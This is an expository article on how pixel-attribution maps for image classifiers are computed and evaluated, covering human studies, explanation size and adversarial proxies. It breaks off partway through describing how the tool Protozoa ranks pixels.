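# Evaluating pixel-attribution methods by explanation size and adversarial examples

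## Pixel-attribution maps and the question of which is best

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that scores every label on a fixed list for a given picture and predicts the label with the highest score. A pixel-attribution map, also called a saliency map, scores each pixel in a picture by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a classifier, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a medical scan led to the computer's recommendation.

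Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these scores, and the results often differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anyone who relies on a map therefore needs a basis for choosing a method.

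*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) uses three methods to explain why the neural network Inception-v3 labels a picture of a Pembroke, a breed of corgi, as "Pembroke". LIME returns a few segments of the picture, Grad-CAM returns a smooth heat map, and SHAP returns a weight for each pixel. All three mark the region with the dog in it, but in different forms and at different levels of detail, which makes it difficult to say which is best.

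To compare attribution maps, researchers sort the pixels in each map in descending order of score. The resulting pixel rankings can be compared directly, for example by checking what the top 10% of pixels contain. However, sorting discards the sizes of the scores, and when a method gives a whole segment the same score, an arbitrary rule has to break the ties.

### How the main methods produce their scores

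Gradient saliency is the simplest method. The gradient of a label's score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel's value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the size of that rate and ignore its sign. For a colour picture they keep the largest of the values for the colour channels:

saliencyᵢ = max over channels of |∂S/∂xᵢ|

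Here S is the label's score and xᵢ is the value of pixel i. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map, so the method is very fast.

Gradient saliency can miss important inputs because it examines the classifier only at the picture itself. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives the input no importance, although the output rose from 0 to 1 only because x increased.

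Integrated Gradients, the method they propose instead, adds up gradients along a path. The path starts from a baseline picture x′, usually all black, and runs in a straight line to the real picture x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The input's score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, the computation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

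SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members, and SHAP treats the pixels as the team and the label's score as the earnings. Start with every pixel missing and put the pixels back one at a time in some order. Note how much the score changes when pixel i returns. The Shapley value of pixel i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

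φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S ranges over every set of pixels that excludes i, v(S) is the score when only the pixels in S are present, and n is the number of pixels. The fraction is the share of pixel orderings in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that sum one contribution per feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must sum to the model's output, a missing feature's contribution must be zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds more to the output.

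The exact sum for Shapley values is too large to compute for pictures. It runs over 2ⁿ sets of n features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, and going through them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the classifier. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP hides random sets of features, runs the classifier on each result and fits a weighted linear regression, whose coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample contained every possible set.

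Shapley values for a linear model can be computed without sampling. Let the score be f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b and let a missing pixel have the value zero. Putting pixel i back then adds wᵢxᵢ regardless of which other pixels are present, so its Shapley value, the average over all orders, is also wᵢxᵢ. (If a missing pixel takes its average value instead, the result is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]).) Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives the same answer. Gradient saliency gives only the size of the weight, |wᵢ|. An invented model with three pixels shows how much the Shapley value and gradient saliency can differ.

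| Pixel | Weight | Value | Gradient saliency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 (1st) | 0 (2nd) |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 (3rd) | 0.8 (1st) |
| C | −2 | 0.3 | 2 (2nd) | −0.6 (3rd) |

Pixel A is black and adds nothing to the score, but the score would change a lot if A became brighter. Gradient saliency ranks pixel B last, even though B supplies all the positive evidence.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also give different attributions when the model is not linear. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all of the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input half of the credit, because the output rises only after both inputs have changed from their baseline values, and each input is the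 second to change in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is somewhat subjective.

Grad-CAM works inside the network. A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture some visual feature occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such stack and compute the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell. The average gradient over grid k is that grid's weight αₖ, and the map is

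ReLU( Σ αₖAᵏ )

where Aᵏ is grid k. The ReLU drops the cells that count against the label. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" marks only the cat and the map for "boxer" marks only the dog, whereas maps from guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, are nearly identical for the two labels. The cost is resolution. For the networks VGG and AlexNet the grid has 14 by 14 cells, so 196 numbers, enlarged to the size of the picture, determine the order of all its pixels.

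LIME needs no access to the network's interior. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. They make many copies of the picture with random sets of patches greyed out and run the classifier on each. Then they fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's coefficient is its score. To keep the explanation readable, they limit the number of patches in it, to ten in their example with photographs. The formula only has to match the classifier near this one picture, but if the classifier is strongly non-linear even there, no linear formula will describe it well.

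*RISE* (2018), short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, introduced a method that also hides parts of the picture at random, but it fits no formula. The software draws a coarse grid of on and off cells, enlarges it to the size of the picture and shifts it by a random amount, which produces a mask M with soft edges. It multiplies the picture by the mask and records the label's score. After a large number of masks, the score of pixel i is

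E[ f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ ] / E[ Mᵢ ]

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel and E is the average over masks. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out, if one ignores the soft edges this is just the mean prediction over the masks that leave pixel i visible. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) names the method's independence from the model's internal structure as its main advantage, and credits the soft masks for its smooth maps.

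### Masking, baseline values and adversarial examples

SHAP, LIME and RISE all depend on removing pixels, but a classifier needs a number at every position in the picture. They therefore use masking, which replaces pixels with a fixed or computed value so that the classifier no longer receives their information. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the simplest form of masking, covering parts of a picture and observing how the classifier's output changed. The replacement value is called the baseline value. Common choices are black, the mean colour of the training pictures (a uniform grey for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs) and a blurred copy of the picture. Some methods use a second neural network to fill in plausible content.

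The choice of baseline can change the attributions considerably. If the picture shows a black dog and the baseline is black, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in Integrated Gradients is zero for every black pixel, so the dog's coat receives no credit however much the classifier relied on it. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee that a black and a mean-colour baseline can give Integrated Gradients scores of opposite sign for most features, with the same model and the same input. They do not regard this as an error, since one baseline compares the picture with black and the other compares it with grey. Masking a large part of a picture with black may also make it unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

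Masking erases pixels, but researchers can also change an image only slightly so that the classifier gives it a different label. The changed image is called an adversarial example. A fast way to make one is to compute the gradient for the current label and shift every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, whichever makes that label less likely. Slower procedures search for the smallest change that works, and Vu and colleagues measure its size as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to the individual values.

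In the linear model, a small change of size d to pixel i moves the score by |wᵢ| × d, so changing the pixels that gradient saliency ranks highest moves the score most. Simonyan and colleagues interpret their saliency scores this way, as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. Blacking out pixel i lowers the score by wᵢxᵢ, so erasing the pixels with the highest Shapley values lowers the score most. A test based on small changes would therefore favour gradient saliency, and one based on masking would favour SHAP, although both maps describe the same model correctly.

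### Faithfulness, plausibility and the lack of a correct map

A map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what a person expects. Faithfulness and plausibility coincide when the model uses what a person would use, which training does not guarantee. If nearly all the Pembrokes in the training pictures stood on grass, the classifier might learn to recognise the grass. A faithful map of the photograph would then mark the grass and not the dog, and a viewer would think the method had failed. A map that marked the dog would look right but hide the classifier's fault.

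Ribeiro and colleagues found this behavior in a real text classifier, which separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation was implausible, but it was useful because it exposed this problem in the data.

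The same confusion enters any test that takes a human drawing as the standard. One such test measures how much of a map falls inside a box drawn around the object, and another, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marked pixels on the leaf. A box around the butterfly would count those pixels as mistakes, yet the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction. *RISE* reports the two kinds of test separately. Its method beat its rivals on automatic measures of what affects the model but was only competitive in the pointing game.

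There is usually no correct map to compare a pixel-attribution map with, because nobody can tell from a large network's weights how much it relied on a particular patch of a photograph. When a map looks odd, the method may be inaccurate, or the model may have done something odd. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that none of the empirical tests they could think of separated these cases from each other, or from the side effects of altering the picture, so they judged methods by axioms such as completeness. But axioms do not identify a single best method, since Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness and still divide the credit for min(x₁, x₂) differently.

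Understanding the network better would solve only part of the problem. The three-pixel model above is fully understood, yet it still has two defensible maps, because how much a pixel matters can mean either how much it contributed to the score or how sensitive the score is to it. There is no correct map until someone decides which of these the map should measure.

Without a correct map to compare against, researchers use proxies, which are quantities they can compute, in place of a map's faithfulness or its usefulness to readers, which are hard to measure. One proxy is explanation size, the share of a picture's pixels, added in the order the map ranks them, that is enough to keep the original label. Another is how easily a map leads to an adversarial example. A computer can calculate both for thousands of pictures without human judgment. However, a good value may not mean a good map. As the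 linear model suggests, a method can do well simply because its definition of importance matches the way the proxy alters the picture.

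## What studies with people measure, and what they cost

Researchers turned to proxies for human judgment partly because it is expensive to collect. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2019), Sun, Chockler and colleagues thought the maps from their tool Protozoa looked better than SHAP's, but conceded that "visually better" is not an objective metric and that agreement with human intuition is "expensive to quantify". They therefore introduced two proxies, one of which uses adversarial examples.

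In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) call evaluation with people the gold standard for testing whether an explanation helps its readers, but treat faithfulness separately. The task also affects what a study with people can establish. Researchers have asked participants to rate maps, predict the classifier's output, spot its errors and make decisions with its help.

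### Rating maps

The easiest way to study maps with people is to ask them which are better. *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about pictures, includes a small study of this kind. Twelve volunteers scored ten examples from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 for the retrained one. The criteria were visual coherence, relevance to the question, and connection to the model's reasoning and answer. The volunteers could judge coherence and relevance by looking, but they could not see which pixels the model had used, so the higher score is evidence only that the retrained model's maps are more plausible.

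Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected ratings on a much larger scale in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. Their PASTA dataset contains about 633,000 ratings from 24 annotators, covering 1,000 pictures, seven networks and 20 explanation methods. Annotators answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the label, which is close to the definition of plausibility, and whether it could be trusted and was easy to understand. A map that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat" may be easy to understand but implausible. Annotators generally preferred maps to the lists of concepts that some methods return, and they gave the best ratings to FullGrad, a gradient-based method.

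Ratings also depend on more than the map's content. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) reports that the way a map is drawn affects how well people think it fits the object. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to fine-grained rating scales because people's opinions differ greatly when they put a number on a vague concept. Asking people to choose between two maps would remove the need for a number, but it would still measure preference.

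### Predicting the classifier's output

Participants' taste matters less when they have to use what they learned from the maps. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, and most groups also saw a map for each picture. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new pictures without maps. Colin and colleagues withheld the maps during the test because a map can reveal the label without helping people understand how the classifier works.

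Their score compares people who trained with maps against people who trained without them:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

They combined the ratios from the three sessions into one number, where a value above 1 means the maps helped. A control group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and did not depend on the classifier.

The experiment covered three situations. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished between the leaves of two plant families, which lay people cannot easily tell apart. The third, trained on ImageNet, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the table, a dagger marks a statistically significant improvement over training without maps.

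| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control maps | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

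In the last session, accuracy on huskies and wolves was 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without maps. No method helped on the foxes. Even a direct test with people does not give one ranking of the methods that holds for every task. Gradient saliency tied for last among the real methods on huskies and wolves but tied for first on leaves.

Colin and colleagues suspect that maps failed on the foxes because they show where the evidence the classifier used is located but don't describe it. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still does not know whether their shape, width or colour decided the label. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But that correlation pools three quite different tasks, so another difference between them might explain it.

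A high utility score is good evidence that people learned something true about the classifier, since liking a map does not improve anyone's predictions. A low score is harder to interpret, because the map may have been unfaithful, or faithful but too complicated to learn from. On the wolf task, a map can also score well by clearly highlighting the background, even if it ranks individual pixels poorly.

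### Spotting errors and deciding with help

People often need to know whether to accept a particular prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total. Many of the pictures showed bird species that few people can identify. Kim and colleagues also hid the names of the predicted labels, so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

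In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones for birds, and 70.8% and 55.2% for ImageNet. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes or has just been told. They had no comparison group without maps, because the labels were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. Without that comparison, the study cannot establish that the maps caused participants to believe the wrong predictions.

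In another task, participants saw four candidate predictions, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on birds, participants chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked participants which of the four the classifier had predicted. When the classifier was wrong, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time. The maps helped them identify the classifier's prediction but gave them almost no help in judging whether it was wrong.

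Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did include a comparison group without maps. Their 320 lay participants saw a picture, the label from the network ResNet-34 and the network's confidence in it, then decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that maximises the label's score
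- a heat map from a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and takes no account of the classifier
- the three most similar training pictures with the predicted label.

On a mix of ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures, people with only the confidence score were right 72.4% of the time. Accuracy was 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 72.1% with the object finder, and the differences among these three kinds of heat map were not statistically significant. People who saw similar training pictures reached 76.1%. The object finder's heat map contains no information about the classifier but was about as useful as Grad-CAM, so success at this task is weak evidence that a map is faithful.

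Nguyen and colleagues repeated the study with photographs of dog breeds. Accuracy fell from 61.7% with the confidence score alone to 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation, a statistically significant drop. On adversarial pictures of dogs, people who saw any kind of explanation tended to agree with the wrong label more often than people who saw only the confidence score. This comparison makes the result better evidence than the HIVE figures that explanations can increase misplaced trust.

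Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether a person and a classifier decide better together by calculating how accurate the classifier would be alone if software accepted every label above a confidence threshold. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the threshold gave 80.8% accuracy, people with the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people with heat maps reached up to 88.8%. On ordinary dog pictures, the threshold gave 81.1%, and people did worse with or without heat maps, except for those who saw similar training pictures, who reached 82.9%. Most people know everyday objects better than dog breeds, so the outcome depends on the person's knowledge as well as on the map. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who saw similar training pictures also did better, averaging 76.7%, while the five with Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%.

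The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found that other kinds of explanation usually outperformed saliency maps. Maps also did worse than a plain confidence score in most comparisons. These are poor results for maps as decision aids, but they do not show which map best describes a classifier.

### Recognising a picture from its top-ranked pixels

Another kind of study resembles the measurement of explanation size, but with a person in place of the classifier. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, masked photographs of faces so that only the top-ranked pixels were visible. They increased the visible share from 5% to 60% in ten steps, and at each step 62 participants reported whether the face was happy or angry, or said they did not know. Lu et al. (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*,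 also gradually revealed pictures to crowd workers.

Biessmann and Refiano compared guided backpropagation, plain gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. People recognised the expression most accurately with guided backpropagation and least accurately with plain gradients. The gap was widest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. When they gave the same masked pictures to the classifier, no method was consistently best, and plain gradients sometimes came first.

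The participants may have needed different pixels from the classifier, as with the Pembroke on grass, so this task measures whether a ranking keeps the pixels people need. Guided backpropagation's win is consistent with that, since its maps show visible structure but, as Selvaraju and colleagues found, can look nearly identical for two different labels. Another weakness of the design is that each participant saw every photograph with all three methods and could have remembered a face from an earlier round. Randomising the order spreads that advantage across the methods but doesn't remove it.

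### Whether automatic scores predict human results

Four of these studies also computed automatic scores for the same methods or maps. Two of the four used localisation scores, such as the pointing game, which rely on boxes drawn around the object.

| Study | Human result | Automatic score | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Accuracy in judging the label | Three localisation scores | r = 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, −0.12 to 0.07 otherwise |
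| Kim and colleagues | Confidence in the prediction | Three localisation scores | Near zero |
| Colin and colleagues | Utility | Deletion test | Weak, possibly negative |
| Biessmann and Refiano | Accuracy in naming the emotion | The classifier's performance on the same masked pictures | Stable ranking by people, no stable ranking by the classifier |

The deletion test masks pixels in order, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how soon the classifier's confidence falls. The deletion score and the classifier's performance on masked pictures are the measures in the table closest to explanation size. None of the four studies measured explanation size itself or how easily a map leads to an adversarial example.

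The results agree, but each rests on limited data. Nguyen and colleagues correlated localisation with accuracy picture by picture, and some pairs of picture and map had only two viewers. Accuracy based on so few people is very noisy, which pulls a correlation towards zero. Colin and colleagues tested six methods in each of three tasks, and Biessmann and Refiano tested three methods in all. Nguyen and colleagues also dropped SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient saliency after a pilot because the maps were too noisy to be useful, so their correlations do not cover the methods that give each pixel its own score. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a better automatic score means a more useful map, but not to estimate how strong the relationship is for any particular proxy.

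### What the studies cost

Suppose a team wants to compare eight methods on 1,000 pictures and have five people rate each map. That makes 40,000 judgments, or about 222 hours at 20 seconds each. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, the wages would be about $2,700.

Wages for lay raters are a modest part of the problem. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a Grad-CAM study with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at $50. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers can budget for such studies as they do for computing. They see the main obstacles as the time, effort and expertise needed to design the study and build its interface, and they published their software to reduce that work.

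Recruiting and training participants also takes time. Nguyen and colleagues gave each participant five practice questions and then 40 test questions, ten of which were only for identifying people who were not following the instructions. They collected more than 466 complete submissions over two pilots and the main study, and used 320 in the main results. Kazmierczak and colleagues designed their procedure with a psychologist, trained the annotators and monitored them throughout. Each annotator gave about 26,000 ratings on average.

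Specialists are much scarcer. If the pictures in the illustration were medical scans, the study would take 222 hours of a radiologist's time, or five and a half working weeks, before any training or repeated measurements. Kazmierczak and colleagues say that studies requiring trained users, such as those in medicine, are often unfeasible.

Each new classifier also needs new maps and new ratings, because a map describes one particular classifier. In the PASTA data, maps for the network ResNet50 generally received better scores than maps for two networks of a different design, so ratings for one classifier would be an unreliable guide to another. Repeating the illustrative comparison at 20 stages of training would take about 4,440 hours of judgments. Adding a method takes less work. Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one kind of map, so a later team can recruit a single new group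 and compare it with the published results, provided the classifier and pictures stay the same.

### Predicting human ratings with a trained model

If human ratings are too expensive to repeat, a model might learn to predict them. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried this with their PASTA-score. They overlay the map on the picture and pass the result through the image encoder of a vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together. A small network then predicts the rating from the encoder's output and the label. They tested it on pictures and explanation methods that had not appeared in training.

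They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. On whether the explanation matched the annotator's own, the best version of the model scored 0.47, against 0.85 for people. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, it scored 0.24, against 0.73. The model therefore captures only some of what people like. The scores for people may be slightly too high, because they compare one annotator's rating with the most common rating for that example, which appears to include the annotator's own vote.

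Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with an earlier automatic measure of human expectations on three methods. They describe the rankings as consistent, although three methods are too few to test a ranking. Both measures place guided backpropagation last, but the earlier one ranks RISE first, while the PASTA-score puts Grad-CAM very slightly ahead of it.

A more basic limitation is that the PASTA-score has no access to the classifier. If two classifiers give a picture the same label for different reasons, the same map will receive the same score for both, even if it is faithful to only one. Kazmierczak and colleagues saw the effect of this when they used the score to steer RISE. With a moderate weight on predicted human approval, the maps located objects slightly better, but when approval was the only goal, they marked irrelevant areas and left out relevant ones. The score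 also favours large highlighted areas, so it would conflict with a proxy that rewards small explanations.

*GLIMPSE* (2025) reuses stored human data instead of predicting new ratings. It compares maps for a vision-language model with a published collection of pictures on which people had marked the regions relevant to a question. It keeps only examples marked by at least three people and averages their markings. To compute one of its scores, it rescales the model's map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the 5% of locations that people marked most strongly. A high score means the map highlights the places people thought relevant. The method needs no new participants, but it measures plausibility and works only for pictures and questions already in the collection.

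### Whether human approval is the right standard

People who judge a map by eye favor maps that look plausible, and *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that confirmation bias can lead them to accept a wrong map as correct. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce maps that do not depend on the model or on the data it learned from. It compares these maps to edge detection, which outlines the objects in a picture without any trained model. Such a map can look convincing even though it contains no information about the classifier.

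Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) warn in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that users tend to overestimate their understanding of a model, which distorts the results of user studies. Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then lowered the rating to 3.5 when they learned how well they had done.

Supporters of human studies reply that explanations exist for people to use, so a measure of their quality should take people into account. Kim and colleagues call interpretability fundamentally human-centric. Colin and colleagues observe that a complete list of a network's parameters would be entirely faithful but too complex for a user to understand. On this view, when an automatic score disagrees with a study of how useful explanations are to people, the score needs correcting.

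This argument is persuasive for studies that measure what people can do with a map, but much less so for ratings, because people can approve of a map that misleads them. A map's usefulness also depends on its purpose. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) notes that researchers do not agree on what the maps are for, and that "Why husky?" is a different question from "Why husky and not Shih Tzu?" A developer looking for faults needs to know what the classifier used, so a map is useful to them only if it is faithful. Someone who only has to decide whether a label is right may do just as well with three similar photographs and no map.

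## Counting the pixels needed to keep the classification

To measure explanation size, software has the classifier label an image from its top-ranked pixels, much as Biessmann and Refiano's participants had to identify a facial expression from the top-ranked pixels of a photograph.

The computation has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original picture and record the label it predicts.
2. Sort the pixels in descending order of attribution score.
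3. Replace every pixel with the baseline value.
4. Restore the original pixels in ranked order, running the classifier after each one, and stop as soon as it predicts the recorded label again.

The restored pixels are the sufficient set, and

explanation size = pixels in the sufficient set / pixels in the picture

A small size means that the highest-ranked pixels are enough evidence for the label. Many ImageNet classifiers take pictures of 224 by 224, or 50,176, pixels. If the label returns after 5,018 of them, the explanation size is 10%, and measuring it takes 5,018 runs of the classifier. Restoring 50 pixels between runs would reduce the number of runs to 101. The result would usually be at most 49 pixels too high, but the software could miss a label that returned and disappeared again between two runs.

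The three-pixel linear model introduced earlier is small enough to measure by hand. Suppose the classifier gives the label whenever the score is above zero, and masking a pixel sets it to zero.

| Ranking | Score after one pixel | After two | After three | Explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value: B, A, C | 0.8 | not needed | not needed | 1/3 |
| Gradient saliency: A, C, B | 0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 3/3 |

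For a linear model like this one, the Shapley ranking always gives the smallest sufficient set, because no k pixels add up to a higher score than the k with the largest contributions. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks because they are not linear.

The stopping rule checks only the label, not the classifier's confidence. With 1,000 labels, one can in principle win with a probability just above 0.1%, and Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, acknowledge that some sufficient sets have very low confidence. The tool SAG instead requires a minimum share of the original confidence. They object that a user can set this threshold so low that any combination of patches passes, including one that the classifier labels as something else.

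A classifier predicts a label even for a completely masked image. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) points out that if this is the original label, the sufficient set is empty. The explanation size is then zero for every map, regardless of its quality.

### Why the sufficient set may not be minimal

A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The procedure adds pixels until the label returns, so the resulting set is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal. In the three-pixel model, gradient saliency produces a set of all three pixels, although pixel B alone is sufficient. Sun and colleagues explain that a high-ranked pixel added early may become unnecessary once later pixels are added, and the procedure never removes it. They expect little redundancy, because higher-ranked pixels have a larger effect on the decision.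 But this expectation assumes the ranking is good, which is what explanation size is supposed to test.

A minimal set also may not be the smallest one. If a picture shows two dogs, either face might be enough for the label "dog", while no smaller part of either face would be. One face could take up 800 pixels and the other 2,000.

Masking the pixels of a sufficient set again one at a time, and leaving masked any that aren't needed to keep the label, can miss a smaller sufficient set when pixels interact. Suppose pixel R keeps the label by itself, but showing exactly one of pixels P and Q changes it. Starting from the set {P, Q, R}, masking any single pixel loses the label, so this method keeps all three even though R alone is enough. To be certain that a set is minimal, one would have to try every combination of its pixels, and a set of 5,018 pixels has more than 10¹⁵¹⁰ combinations.

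No known shortcut avoids this problem for every classifier. Sun and colleagues described it as DP-complete, a category of computational difficulty, based on an older result about causal models in general. In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Chockler and colleagues prove that checking whether a given set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, which places it in a lower class. Co-NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Here the proof would be a smaller sufficient set, which can be confirmed by running the classifier once. A fast method for any co-NP-complete problem would yield a fast method for every problem in co-NP, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

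The proof starts from a standard hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula is false for every setting of its variables. Each variable becomes a pixel, visible for true and masked for false. An imaginary classifier gives the label when either the formula is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. If the formula can never be true, only the complete picture gets the label, so the complete set of pixels is minimal. If the formula can be true, the complete set is not minimal, because either a smaller set gets the label or the complete picture does not. A fast test for minimal sets would therefore solve the logical problem quickly.

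The proof allows for classifiers that are arbitrarily hard to analyse, so a trained network may be easier to analyse on many photographs. Researchers still normally have to approximate the smallest sufficient set, and the explanation size they report is an upper limit on its size. A large value can mean that the map's pixel ranking is poor or that the classifier needs a large part of that picture under any ranking, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

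### The smallest sufficient region

Before explanation size was introduced, *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defined the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of a picture that by itself allows a confident classification. It also defined the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. The paper describes earlier work by Zhou et al., who looked for a sufficient region by starting with the complete picture and repeatedly replacing patches with the mean colour while preserving the label's score.

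Dabkowski and Gal trained a second neural network to produce regions that work in both ways. To score the results they used a crop instead of masking. They draw the tightest rectangle around the whole region, enlarge its contents to the classifier's input size and run the classifier on them:

score = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

Here a is the rectangle's share of the picture, p is the probability of the label, and lower scores are better. Using natural logarithms, a crop of 20% with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.50. A crop of 5% with a probability of 0.5 scores −2.30, so a smaller area can outweigh a considerable loss of confidence. The limit of 0.05 prevents extremely small crops from dominating.

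They cropped because masking adds information to the picture as well as removing it. A green patch, for instance, might count as evidence of grass. But cropping works poorly for methods that score every pixel separately. If the top 5% of pixels in a SHAP ranking are scattered across the picture, the rectangle around them covers nearly all of it. Explanation size ignores how the pixels are arranged, so it can be used to compare scattered and compact maps, although a person may find a scattered set much harder to read.

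### How Protozoa ranks pixels

Sun and colleagues introduced explanation size in 2019, alongside their adversarial proxy, to compare Protozoa with SHAP. Protozoa borrows its ranking from fault localization, a family of techniques for finding errors in software. A programmer runs a faulty program on many tests and records which statements each test executes. Statements that execute often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones are the first suspects. In Protozoa, the pixels take the place of the statements, and copies of the picture with random pixels masked take the place of the tests. The classifier either keeps the original label for a copy or loses it. For each pixel, the software counts four kinds of copy:

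- a: pixel visible, label kept
- b: pixel visible, label lost
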